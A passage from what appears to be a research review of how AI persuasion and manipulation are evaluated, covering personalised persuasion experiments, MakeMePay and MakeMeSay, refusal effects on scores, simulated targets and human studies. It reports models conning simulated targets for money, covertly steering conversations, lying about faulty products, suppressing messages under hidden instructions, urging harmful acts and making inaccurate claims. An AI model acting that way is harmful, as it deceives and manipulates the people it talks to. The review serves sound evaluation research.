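False profiles clearly lowered the ratings of GPT-4.5's posts, so the model must have used the attributes visibly enough for readers to notice when they were wrong. But correct profiles did not raise the ratings; its generic posts scored 4.94 and its correctly tailored posts 4.93. An evaluator who compared only correct with false profiles would have reported that personalisation added 0.38 points, when the whole difference came from the harm done by the false profiles.

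The donation result is harder to interpret because the 13.7% gain pools human authors with GPT-4.5, so we can't attribute it to either. The researchers reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment, in which tailoring hadn't raised donations, but recruited new human authors, who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a ten-dollar prize. These authors may have been better at tailoring, or the two experiments' results may differ by chance. The posts also competed for the same ten cents, so the result shows which posts received a larger share, not whether personalisation made anyone more generous.

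### Live signals and remembered conversations

Wei and colleagues gave the model information that changed during the conversation, unlike a profile, which is fixed beforehand. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size, and each had four short conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the participant had chosen. In two of the four, the model received measurements for each turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants didn't know the model was receiving these measurements until halfway through the experiment.

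Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Across all the conversations, their opinions also moved 0.57 points further towards its position on a scale from 1 to 7 when it had them. That would be about 9.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, more than twenty times the gain in the British experiments. But the interval runs from about 1 to 18 points, and the design doesn't isolate the effect of the signals, because the researchers also removed the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt to it in the conversations without them.

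In a pre-test by the same team, four judges looked for signs that the model had adapted its reply to the person's emotion. They saw this adaptation in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both the signals and the instruction to use them, in 15.1% when it had only the instruction, and in 2.8% when it had only the signals. So the signals changed what the model wrote when it was told to use them, but these results don't show whether they helped it read the person correctly. Giving the model the same instruction with somebody else's heartbeat would separate the two effects, much as a false profile does.

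Memory of earlier conversations is closer to what an ordinary chatbot would have. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind study, had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The study randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier sessions, one that received a summary of a long questionnaire about their life and personality, or one that started afresh each day. How competent, useful and close people found the chatbot changed over the week, mainly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

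The chatbots in that study had no position to argue for, so it doesn't measure a persuasion effect. It is still indirectly relevant, because the more someone tells a chatbot about herself, the more it can use to persuade her later. An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), which Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues describe, had a similar result. Access to past chats didn't make the AI more appealing or affect people's social and emotional health, but it did make them more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool. None of these experiments had the model search for a target's public posts before writing to her, which a fraudster could do.

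### Why the gains are usually small

Choosing the wrong attributes is probably not the main reason personalization adds so little, because better information did not do much better in the British experiments. A person's own account of why she holds a view added less than a point, and nine further facts about her didn't visibly raise the figure. Age and gender may still be poor guides to what persuades a person, which would explain why Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain. Salvi and colleagues, however, got their large estimate using six ordinary survey answers. None of these studies gave the model private circumstances such as a bereavement or a debt, which may hardly affect an opinion about rail fares but do affect the choice of a pension fund.

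A model might also fail to use the information it has about a person. In the pre-test with heart rates, a model that received the data without instructions for using them behaved almost as if it had none. This can't explain every null result. False profiles lowered GPT-4.5's ratings in the charity experiment, so it must have used the donors' attributes. The reward model in the British experiments was trained on more than 56,000 conversations, about half of them with personal details attached, so it had plenty of data from which to learn which replies suited which people. But it could only choose among the drafts it was given, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't report a false-profile comparison, which would have shown how much the details changed the replies.

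The conversation may also supply the missing context. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model can ask its target for information. In the British experiments, the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, so even if the model began with no information, the person would have stated their main objection well before the end. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, people revealed less because they were randomly assigned a side to defend. Someone who favours keeping the penny but has to argue for scrapping it isn't telling GPT-4 what she thinks. That could be one reason why personal details seemed to help more in those debates.

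But tailoring didn't help Hackenburg and Margetts's readers at all, though they couldn't reply and so should have shown the largest benefit if conversation were hiding it. There is also some doubt about how much models gain from what people tell them in conversation. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes experiments in which the persuader, either a human or OpenAI's o3, was shown what the target knew and wanted or had to find out. In a tightly controlled first experiment, humans beat o3 when this information was hidden. In two more realistic experiments, o3 matched or beat the humans, even though it appealed to the target's knowledge and wishes less often than in the first. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that telling a model to draw out the person's views before arguing worked less well than just telling it to be persuasive. To settle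 whether conversation hides the benefit of tailoring, an experiment would have to vary both what the model knows about the target and whether the target can reply. The British experiments measured personalisation only within conversations.

Most of the results fit the explanation that a good generic argument leaves little for tailoring to add. GPT-4.5's generic charity posts were already better liked than the posts human authors wrote with correct profiles, and tailoring improved its score by an amount that chance could explain. The human authors started lower and gained more likes from tailoring. In politics, evidence about an issue tends to work on people of all kinds, so the same reply is often the best one for nearly everybody. The value of context, as defined in the previous section, is then close to zero. But the most persuasive conversations in the British experiments moved people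 by almost 16 points, compared with the average of 9.4, so there was room for personal details to add more than they did.

Noels and colleagues disagree with this reading. They argue that a sender can always ignore personal data, so personalisation only adds options, and the null results may just show that researchers don't yet know how to do it well. This is right for an ideal sender, but real models can do worse with more information. According to the same survey, in debates run by Timm and colleagues (2025), personalisation alone sometimes lost to a simple baseline, and it became highly effective only when the model used the personal details to decide how to present statistics it had made up. The 0.43-point figure comes from the methods that Hackenburg and colleagues tried and from models available by May 2025, so it may not hold for other methods or later models.

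### How many people a null result needs

Some of the disagreement may be about nothing more than sample size. Suppose that giving the chatbot a saver's file really would move savers one point further. To detect this, an evaluator needs one group that talks to the chatbot with the file and another that talks to it without. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of people in each group is

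n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² ≈ 9,800.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 2 is there because both groups' averages contain sampling error.

Most of the spread in final ratings existed before anyone talked to a chatbot, and an evaluator who recorded people's earlier opinions can remove it. If earlier and later ratings correlate at 0.8, the earlier rating accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variance in the later one. Adjusting for the earlier rating therefore reduces the required sample to 36% of 9,800, or about 3,500 people per group. Subtracting the earlier rating from the later one instead would require about 3,900.

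Halving the gain quadruples the number of people, which is why small gains are so expensive to find.

| True gain from context | People per group, final rating only | People per group, adjusting for a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 390 | 140 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 880 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 3,500 |
| 0.43 points | 53,000 | 19,000 |

An experiment with 150 people in each group, as in the GPT-4 debates, would reliably detect a gain of about five points on this scale but would usually miss much smaller gains. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues planned their five-day study to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, which would be 7.5 points here. That target is sensible for a study of how people feel about a chatbot, but if the study found no difference between the versions with and without memory, the true effect could still be many times larger than 0.43 points. The interval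 around the British estimate is narrow enough that the pooled data could have detected a gain of about 0.3 points.

Small studies can also overstate effects. With few participants, only a large estimate reaches statistical significance, so significant estimates tend to be too large. The heart-rate study gained precision by comparing each of its 24 participants with themselves, but its interval still ran from 1 to 18 points. The true effect may well be near the bottom of that range.

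An evaluator who reports "no significant benefit from personalisation" should therefore also give the confidence interval. If it runs from −2 to +3 points and the chatbot moves people by 9 points on average, personalisation could still be adding a third to its effect. Measuring the benefit in a vulnerable group requires a larger sample. If one saver in ten has recently been widowed, a study designed to detect a one-point gain among widowed savers would need 3,500 of them in each arm, and the evaluator would have to approach about 70,000 people.

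### Which gaps more context can close

Evaluators can fill gaps in what the model knows about the target by supplying the missing details. In a single conversation about a political issue, this would probably raise the estimated effect by less than a point, so a test that gives the model no personal details isn't far off. That may not hold for pensions or health, where private circumstances matter more. None of these experiments told a model about someone's private troubles and instructed it to exploit them.

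Giving the model more information about the target doesn't raise the stakes. In the second charity experiment, people gave away 71% of their bonus on average, which was easy because the bonus was ten cents. Even if the chatbot had known every detail of their finances, it would still have been asking for ten cents, and we could learn little from its success about whether they would hand over their savings.

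These experiments also can't reproduce the effects of time and trust. In the five-day study, one group returned every day to a chatbot that remembered nothing, and perceived closeness still depended mainly on returning. A summary in a model's instructions can't replace those repeated visits.

Giving a model information about the target also doesn't reveal its ability if it refuses the task. A model that won't frighten a stranger about her pension may refuse just as firmly when told that she is a widow, and her details might even make it more cautious.

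## Automated tests with simulated targets and model judges

Automated tests use a language model to play the target, grade the result, or do both, so they need no human volunteers. A test with volunteers needs thousands in each group to detect a one-point gain from personal context. OpenAI developed two automated tests of this kind, the games MakeMePay and MakeMeSay.

### How MakeMePay and MakeMeSay work

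In MakeMePay, the evaluated model plays a con artist and a second model plays a target who has $100. In the version that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, the two exchange messages until the target donates or walks away, for at most ten rounds. The target is told to be cautious, but it can donate at any point by writing a tag with an amount. After each reply, a program looks for the tag. If there is no tag but the target has mentioned a sum of money, another model works out from the reply how much the target gave. The score is the average number of dollars donated per game over 250 games.

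An average of $10 could mean that one target in ten handed over everything or that every target gave $10. The stopping rule also affects which strategies succeed. Real fraud often starts small, with a con artist asking for perhaps $1 to build trust before asking for more. In this game, that strategy would score only $1, no matter how much the later requests might have raised, because the game ends as soon as the target pays.

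In MakeMeSay, the evaluated model receives a secret codeword and has to get the target to say it without noticing. If the codeword is "umbrella", the model might ask about a holiday in Scotland and what the target packed. After 15 rounds, the target has to guess the codeword, and a model judge decides whether the guess is correct. The evaluated model wins if the target said "umbrella" first and then failed to identify it as the codeword. The score is the share of 50 codewords on which the model wins. The target loses nothing by saying "umbrella" and doesn't have to change its mind, so the game measures only one part of manipulation, how well a model can covertly steer a conversation.

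OpenAI (2024) used both games to test its o1 models. According to Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models?*, o1 succeeded about 40% of the time in MakeMeSay. In MakeMePay, the target handed over money about 25% of the time before OpenAI added safety measures and about 11% afterwards. This drop could mean that the safety measures made o1 worse at conning the target, or that they made it refuse more often. Other evaluators can run MakeMePay on any developer's models with Inspect's *Make Me Pay*, a version for the UK government's testing software.

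### Nine tests on the same fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues compared nine tests, including both games, on fifteen models ranging from a small Llama model to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1 mini played the target in every test that had one, and GPT-4o was the judge where needed. Using a separate model as the target fixed a flaw in three of the original tests, where the evaluated model had played its own target and could have looked persuasive just because it was gullible.

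The last column of the table gives the correlation between each test's ranking and a measure of general capability, which the researchers computed from one test of knowledge and reasoning and one of instruction following.

| Test | What the model has to do | What decides the score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for an opinion on a social or political issue | The target's own rating | 0.90 |
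| Rationale | Justify a choice between two arguments | A model judge | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | The target's questionnaire answers | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | A scoring model trained on human judgements | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant target into something harmless | A model judge | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the target to say a codeword | A word search and a model judge | 0.58 |
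| MakeMePay | Get the target to hand over money | Dollars donated | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a falsehood | The target's answer to a factual question | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a group of three models | The other two models' final answers | Not computed, because the test was unreliable |

Seven different models came first on at least one test. The average correlation between the eight reliable tests was 0.25, and the two most similar tests correlated at 0.73. The average could change with a different sample of models. With only fifteen models, its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.50.

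The limited agreement between tests came mainly from the weaker models, since the smallest ones ranked near the bottom on most tests. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own computers and 0.00 among the other five, the frontier models. A regulator would get a different answer from almost every test about which of those five was most persuasive.

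### Why noise does not explain the disagreement

Two tests of the same property can rank models differently just because each used a limited number of questions or conversations. A correction for this dates from 1904. A test's reliability is roughly the share of the variation in its scores that would reappear with a fresh set of items. The remaining variation is noise, which spreads the scores out without making two tests move together, so the observed correlation is lower than the true one:

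observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B).

Dividing the observed correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities gives an estimate of their correlation without measurement error. The two least reliable of the eight tests, Reduce Meat and Benign Request, have reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.90, and √(0.82 × 0.90) is about 0.86. If these two tests measured exactly the same thing, their rankings would therefore correlate at only about 0.86. If their observed correlation were 0.25, the corrected figure would be 0.25 / 0.86, or about 0.29.

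Dementaviciute and colleagues made the largest correction for noise that their data allowed, using the low end of each test's reliability estimate. The average correlation between tests rose only from 0.25 to 0.29. For noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.7 to 0.25, both tests would need a reliability of about 0.36, far below that of any of the eight tests.

The correction is less informative about the five frontier models. The reliabilities measure how consistently a test separates all fifteen models, which is easier when some are very weak. A test could reliably distinguish a small Llama model from GPT-5.6 Sol and still be poor at ranking the five frontier models. Noise may therefore explain more of the disagreement about these five than about all fifteen.

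### What refusals do to a score

Much of the disagreement comes from models that decline some tasks and not others. In the False Claim test, a model's score is approximately

score = share of attempts in which it argues as asked × success rate in those attempts,

because an attempt that corrects the falsehood almost never convinces the target of it. GPT-5.6 Sol argued for the falsehood in 36% of its paragraphs and succeeded in 91% of those, which gives 0.36 × 0.91, or about 0.33. EXAONE 4.0.1, a model from the South Korean company LG, argued as asked in 88% of its paragraphs. A model that did so and succeeded at the median rate of 63% would score 0.88 × 0.63, or about 0.55. The second model would look far more dangerous although it convinces the target less often when it tries.

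The share of paragraphs in which a model declined ranged from 12% to 84% across the fifteen models. This share largely determined the ranking, and its correlation with the final score was −0.81.

Counting only the paragraphs that argued for the falsehood isn't a perfect solution either, because nobody knows how GPT-5.6 Sol would have done on the other 64%. Its success rate over the whole set would be 33% if it had failed on all of them and 97% if it had succeeded on all of them, and its true ability on these claims could be anywhere in between. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of MakeMeSay, so its success rate if it had played could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

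Published tests have no common rule for refusals. Of the seven academic studies from which Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted tests, five don't mention refusals, one treats them as failed outputs, and one reports them as a separate safety result. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refusals as zero in their main analysis, then repeated it without refused or empty attempts, which raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that increase came from removing a single result, Claude Fable 5.1's zero on MakeMeSay.

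The true effect of refusals is probably larger, because this analysis excluded only open refusals. A model that writes a correction when asked for a falsehood has also refused, but an automatic check for phrases such as "I can't help" won't detect that. The researchers measured such evasions only for False Claim. When they scored that test only on the paragraphs that argued as asked, its average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

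### General capability and the type of task

Capability also affects which tests agree. Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlate at 0.56, but the correlation fell to −0.01 when Dementaviciute and colleagues removed the part of each ranking that capability predicts, so the agreement may not show that both tests measure persuasiveness. The same adjustment raised the correlation between False Claim and Reduce Meat from −0.11 to 0.39, because more capable models decline False Claim more often. Across all eight tests, it reduced the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15.

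The five tests of rational persuasion correlated with each other at 0.56 on average. The three reliable manipulation tests hardly correlated with each other (0.03) or with the rational persuasion tests (0.06). This fits the explanation that models seldom refuse to argue honestly, so those scores mostly reflect ability, while manipulation scores also depend on what each developer has trained its models to refuse. However, the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the eight tests, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of groupings.

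They also had to change every test to fit the shared setup, including setting shorter limits on some answers. A 512-token cap on debate messages (a few hundred words) probably caused much of Mislead Debate's unreliability. When they regenerated the answers without the cap, the new ranking correlated at only 0.21 with the capped one. Their results apply to the adapted tests, and the original tests might agree with each other more or less. Using one target and one judge throughout should, if anything, have made the tests agree more, but a target that gives in easily can hide differences between strong persuaders.

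### Manipulation across different environments

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found even less agreement within a single set of tests. It ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, through 13,590 scenarios in six environments. In one, the model sells a product and answers a scripted buyer's factual questions about it. In another, two models split 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them. If one model's true value is 1 and the other honestly claims 20, the first would get about 5 tokens by telling the truth and 80 by claiming a value of 80.

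When the instructions permitted manipulation, the correlation between the models' rankings in the first five environments averaged 0.055. The average excludes the sixth environment because Zaman and colleagues added it later to check a prediction from the first five. The model that manipulated most in a debate environment manipulated least in the sales one. The researchers conclude that models have no general tendency to manipulate that carries over between tasks.

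There are reasons to doubt that conclusion. With only six models, a rank correlation between two environments has to reach nearly 0.9 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and the 0.055 is an average of ten uncorrected correlations. The environments also measure quite different things. The committee environment scores the bias in a model's private ratings before any discussion, while the village environment scores how many tokens the model keeps for itself instead of contributing to a common pool. Neither score measures influence on anyone, so the low correlation may reflect the environments more than the models.

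Different changes increased manipulation in different environments, which is a more useful result for test design. Zaman and colleagues varied the model's instructions, from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission, as well as the reward and how much manipulation would help. In the sales environment, product quality mattered over three times as much as the instructions, and models gave more false or misleading answers when an honest answer would have lost the sale. In the village environment, the instructions mattered most. An evaluator who gave a model only good products to sell could find almost no deception under any instructions, even if the model would lie about a faulty product.

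The sixth environment tested this pattern by having a model sort someone's inbox while a hidden instruction discouraged it from passing on messages about a certain topic, such as billing complaints. As the researchers had predicted, the wording of the instructions mattered more than the number of messages on that topic. Claude Opus 4.7 suppressed almost no messages, even when explicitly permitted to. Llama 3.3 suppressed about a fifth more of the targeted messages than of the others, even when its instructions forbade it.

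### What a simulated target can stand in for

Seven of the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran use a simulated target, which the evaluator has to invent. A real 61-year-old saver may have a brother who distrusts fund managers, whether or not anyone thought to ask about him, but a simulated saver has one only if the evaluator wrote him into the persona or the model happens to make him up. The target in MakeMePay has $100, but no rent to pay and no memory of an earlier scam. Tests like these therefore can't reveal a vulnerability that the evaluator overlooked.

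The evaluator also decides how hard the target is to persuade. In the Benign Request test, the target has one of five personalities, such as anxious or averse to conflict. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that the target agreed to almost every request unless it was also instructed to resist. The success rate in such a test therefore depends at least as much on the target's instructions as on the persuader.

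Changing the persona may change the ranking of models as well as their scores. The Reduce Meat test has one persona that is easy to persuade and one that is hard, and the rankings of the fifteen models on the two correlated at −0.30. Some of this is noise, because each ranking is based on only 40 conversations per model. Still, an evaluator who used only the easy persona could have reached quite a different conclusion from one who used only the hard one. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with a Claude model as the target changed the rankings less. In short reruns of two other tests, the old and new rankings correlated at 0.77 and 0.83.

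Adding demographic detail to a persona may not make it more realistic. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers check simulated people against real ones, describes an experiment by Wang, Morgenstern and colleagues with 3,200 participants from 16 identity groups. They compared what models wrote when playing a member of a group with what members and outsiders wrote, and they warn that models can misportray such groups and flatten the differences within them. A model asked to play a recently widowed nurse may therefore write what other people imagine such a nurse would say.

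### Simulated targets compared with people

The most direct check is to give a model and a person the same argument and see whether it persuades both. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, using posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changed it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models then played the poster and judged each reply separately.

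The best of them, GPT-5.5, gave the same answer as the real poster about 59% of the time. Since half the replies had succeeded, guessing would be right 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts what chance would produce, and here it is

(0.59 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.18,

where 1 would be perfect agreement. The lowest of the eight, GPT-4o mini, scored 0.08. The models agreed with each other considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so using several models as targets and averaging their answers wouldn't necessarily bring the result closer to a human one.

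The models also differed greatly in how often they reported being persuaded. Based on the published error rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reported being persuaded by about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 by about 33%, when the true figure was 50%. A persuader could therefore more than double its measured success rate by being tested on Gemini instead of GLM.

Without a human comparison, these figures are only weak evidence against the models. It is hard to predict whether one stranger changed his mind, and another person reading the same thread might not do much better than 59%. The systematic differences between the models and real posters are more worrying. Real posters were more open to replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.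 A simulated target like this could make fear and guilt look less effective than they are, and those are among the most important techniques for a manipulation test to assess.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested a persuader that offered no arguments. In each turn it wrote only that the proposition was true, or that it was false. It moved an ordinary language model playing the target 7.6 points further on a 100-point scale than GPT-5 did. In one conversation about government censorship of the internet, the target's agreement rose from 3 to 92 after the persuader simply repeated its claim, while GPT-5 had hardly moved it. When the researchers ranked this persuader alongside five current models, it came second.

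Moore and colleagues then built a different target. It stores a small network of linked beliefs, such as "short videos reduce attention span" and "social media are making people stupid", and updates them by a fixed rule after each message. The empty persuader came last against this target, and Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much less persuasive than it had before, so the ranking of persuaders depended on the target.

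It is less certain that the new target resembles a person. A model judge gave its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for the ordinary simulated target, but the score's validity depends on how accurately the judge recognizes human behavior. In a small test against real participants' belief changes, the average error was almost the same for the new target (0.143) and the ordinary one (0.145). The comparison with the empty persuader used only simulated targets, so it assumes that repetition alone would not persuade people. That is plausible for a claim about censorship, although people sometimes come to believe what they hear repeatedly.

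In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, o3 lost to human persuaders in the first experiment but not in the later ones. A change of target may also explain this difference. The first target was a scripted program that responded rationally, and in the later experiments people played the same role. The researchers had suggested in advance that people might respond to rhetoric that the program ignored, or volunteer information that it gave only when asked. An evaluator who stopped after the first experiment would have underestimated o3.

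### Model judges compared with people

Model judges agree with people better when they only classify or compare texts. In the Rationale test, the judge decides which of two justifications is more persuasive. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared its decisions with 211 human ones and found 77% agreement (kappa 0.62). A second judge from a different developer ranked the fifteen models almost identically on Rationale and MakeMeSay, but the two judges' rankings correlated at only 0.73 on Benign Request. Only Rationale had published human verdicts, so it is unknown whether model judges agree with people as well on the other judged tests.

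This kind of agreement is about which argument seems more persuasive, and the previous section described people who admired an argument without changing their minds. Even a judge that matched human ratings perfectly would only measure how persuasive an argument seems to readers, which is a substitute for measuring its efficacy.

The choice of scoring rule can also reverse a result. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports debates among 22 human and model participants. People made 9,702 comparisons of the debates, which put all nine language-model setups at the top for persuasiveness. The setups dropped substantially in the rankings when a program applied formal rules of argument to judge who had won on logic. An automated test that graded logic would have underestimated how persuasive people found the models.

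### What automated tests do well

Many of these problems matter less if the question is whether a model will attempt persuasion at all. The Attempt to Persuade Eval, which Kowal and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests this on 600 topics in six categories, from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and mass murder. A model judge decides whether each of the persuader's messages was an attempt to persuade, regardless of whether the target changes its mind. The simulated target only has to state an opposing view and keep the conversation going, so it matters much less whether its beliefs change as a person's would.

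Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time (a kappa of 0.66). The sample left out open refusals, which are easy to spot. Kowal and colleagues also tried a finer scale, telling a model to write with a random strength from 1 to 100. The judge identified the number about 2% of the time and repeatedly gave the same few answers, such as 85. The test therefore doesn't distinguish weak attempts from skilled ones.

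The choice of target still had some effect. With GPT-4o as the persuader, changing the target from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the first-round refusal rate on the most harmful topics from 28% to 19%, probably because the new target's opening statement differed. This change was small compared with the differences between models, and every judge the researchers tried still found that GPT-4o attempted persuasion on most of these topics.

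Researchers can't ethically run this test on people, because they would have to try to talk volunteers into acts such as joining a terrorist group. Kowal and colleagues note that an undisclosed persuasion study on ChangeMyView caused serious ethical concern even though it avoided such subjects. Testing only harmless topics isn't enough, because a model's behaviour on them doesn't predict its behaviour on harmful ones. Every model attempted persuasion on the harmless topics, but the models differed widely on the harmful ones. A model that refuses to help with a crime may also still promote it. GPT-4o refused all 100 direct requests for help with seriously harmful acts, but in 59 of 100 cases it tried to persuade someone else to commit them.

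Automated tests are also quick enough to repeat. Kowal and colleagues' evaluation takes about ten minutes for a model accessed through its developer's online service, so they could also test a version of GPT-4o that had been further trained to remove its safeguards. This version attempted persuasion in at least 93% of cases in every harmful category, so the original model's refusals were weak evidence of what it could be made to do.

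*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the most harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it on about 90%, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rates had risen and fallen across successive Gemini Pro releases with no overall trend, so the result for one version was a poor predictor of the result for the next.

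The results also depended on the models' settings and instructions. Gemini 3 Pro's rate dropped from about 90% to about 25% when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high, which lets a model reason longer before it answers. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both settings. Removing two sentences from Gemini's instructions, one that described the exercise as research and one that urged it to persuade as if its life depended on it, reduced its rate to 75%. An evaluator can test such variations in an afternoon with a simulated target, whereas an experiment on people would need another group of volunteers for each one.

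## Experiments on how far models change people's opinions

Simulated targets respond differently from people, so evaluators still have to test a model on people to learn how far it changes their opinions. These experiments have had very different results. Some found that models persuade no better than human writers, and a recent one found that they beat world-championship debaters. The difference is partly due to better models, and much of the rest comes from what the researchers compared the model with, how they instructed it, and when they measured the result.

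### The standard design

Most of these experiments use the design from the pension example, with ratings before and after the conversation and a randomly assigned control group. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used this design in the British experiments they ran between December 2024 and May 2025, with three ratings per issue and conversations of two to ten turns.

Researchers who assign participants at random can conclude that the conversation caused the difference between the groups, unless too many people drop out. If those who dislike being argued with leave halfway through, the model will look more persuasive than it is. In the British experiments, 1.7% to 3.5% of participants left after assignment without giving a final rating. The main results held when the researchers assumed that none of these people had changed their minds.

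The result is an average, so it can't reveal a tactic that works on only a few people. It also depends on which participants the evaluator includes. In the British experiments, the average was 9.4 points across all participants but 15.2 among those who initially disagreed with the statement.

### A message or a conversation

The same model persuades more in a conversation than in a single message. In the British experiments, a 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted readers' opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the corresponding figures were 6.9 and 3.6 points. An evaluator who tested only messages would have measured about two-thirds of each model's effect in conversation.

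Conversations may work better because the model can answer objections, or because a nine-minute conversation has room for many more arguments than a 200-word message. This comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. An experiment could do so by having some participants read a transcript of someone else's conversation, which would contain as much text but no replies to their own objections. The size of the advantage is also less certain than it appears from these numbers, since Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues note that their result contrasts sharply with that of *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, a smaller study.

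### Model size, training and instructions

Elicitation and the choice of model can each change a persuasion effect by several points, though bigger models are not always more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured a model's size by the computing power used in its initial training. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13), so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2 points if the trend continued.

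Later training can matter more than model size. The researchers tested two versions of GPT-4o that they believed were the same size, and the March 2025 version moved people's opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version. On the trend above, a gain of 3.5 points would take about 160 times as much computing power (10^(3.5/1.59)). This conversion is rough, because size had no reliable relationship with persuasion among models whose developers had each done their own later training. The March version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger, moved them by 10.5 and 9.1.

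The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Further training on conversations that had worked added only 0.26 points, which chance could explain. Using a reward model to choose among draft replies added 2.3 points for open models, which otherwise moved people by 7.3 points. It raised a small version of Llama 3.1 from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. An evaluator who finds that a small open model is a weak persuader as released therefore can't assume it will stay weak once someone has trained it to persuade.

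Changing a model's instructions takes fewer resources than other forms of elicitation. Models told to argue from facts and evidence (the information prompt) shifted opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Asking models to fit their arguments to the person's moral values had a smaller effect than the simple instruction.

An instruction that makes one model most persuasive can work poorly on another. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested the information prompt from the British experiments on newer models. In November 2025, 6,157 people either had a conversation with a model that argued against their view on immigration or the minimum wage, or were in a control group. The table shows how many percentage points the conversation added to the share of people who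 supported the model's side.

| Model | Plain instruction to persuade | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four with the plain instruction and the least persuasive with the information prompt. These estimates have standard errors of about 2 to 5 points, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain. But the information prompt had also made GPT-4.1 less persuasive in the team's earlier experiment, lowering its effect from 17.1 to 12.7. An evaluator who used only the prompt that had worked best in Britain would have ranked GPT-5 last. Evaluators need to try several instructions on each model to estimate its ability.

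### Information and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. They counted the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations and compared the counts across the eight sets of instructions. Each additional claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

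These additional claims were often wrong. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the information prompt reduced the accuracy of the March version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. The researchers also selected the 500 conversations that they predicted would be the most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points and contained 22 claims on average, of which 30%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

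False claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

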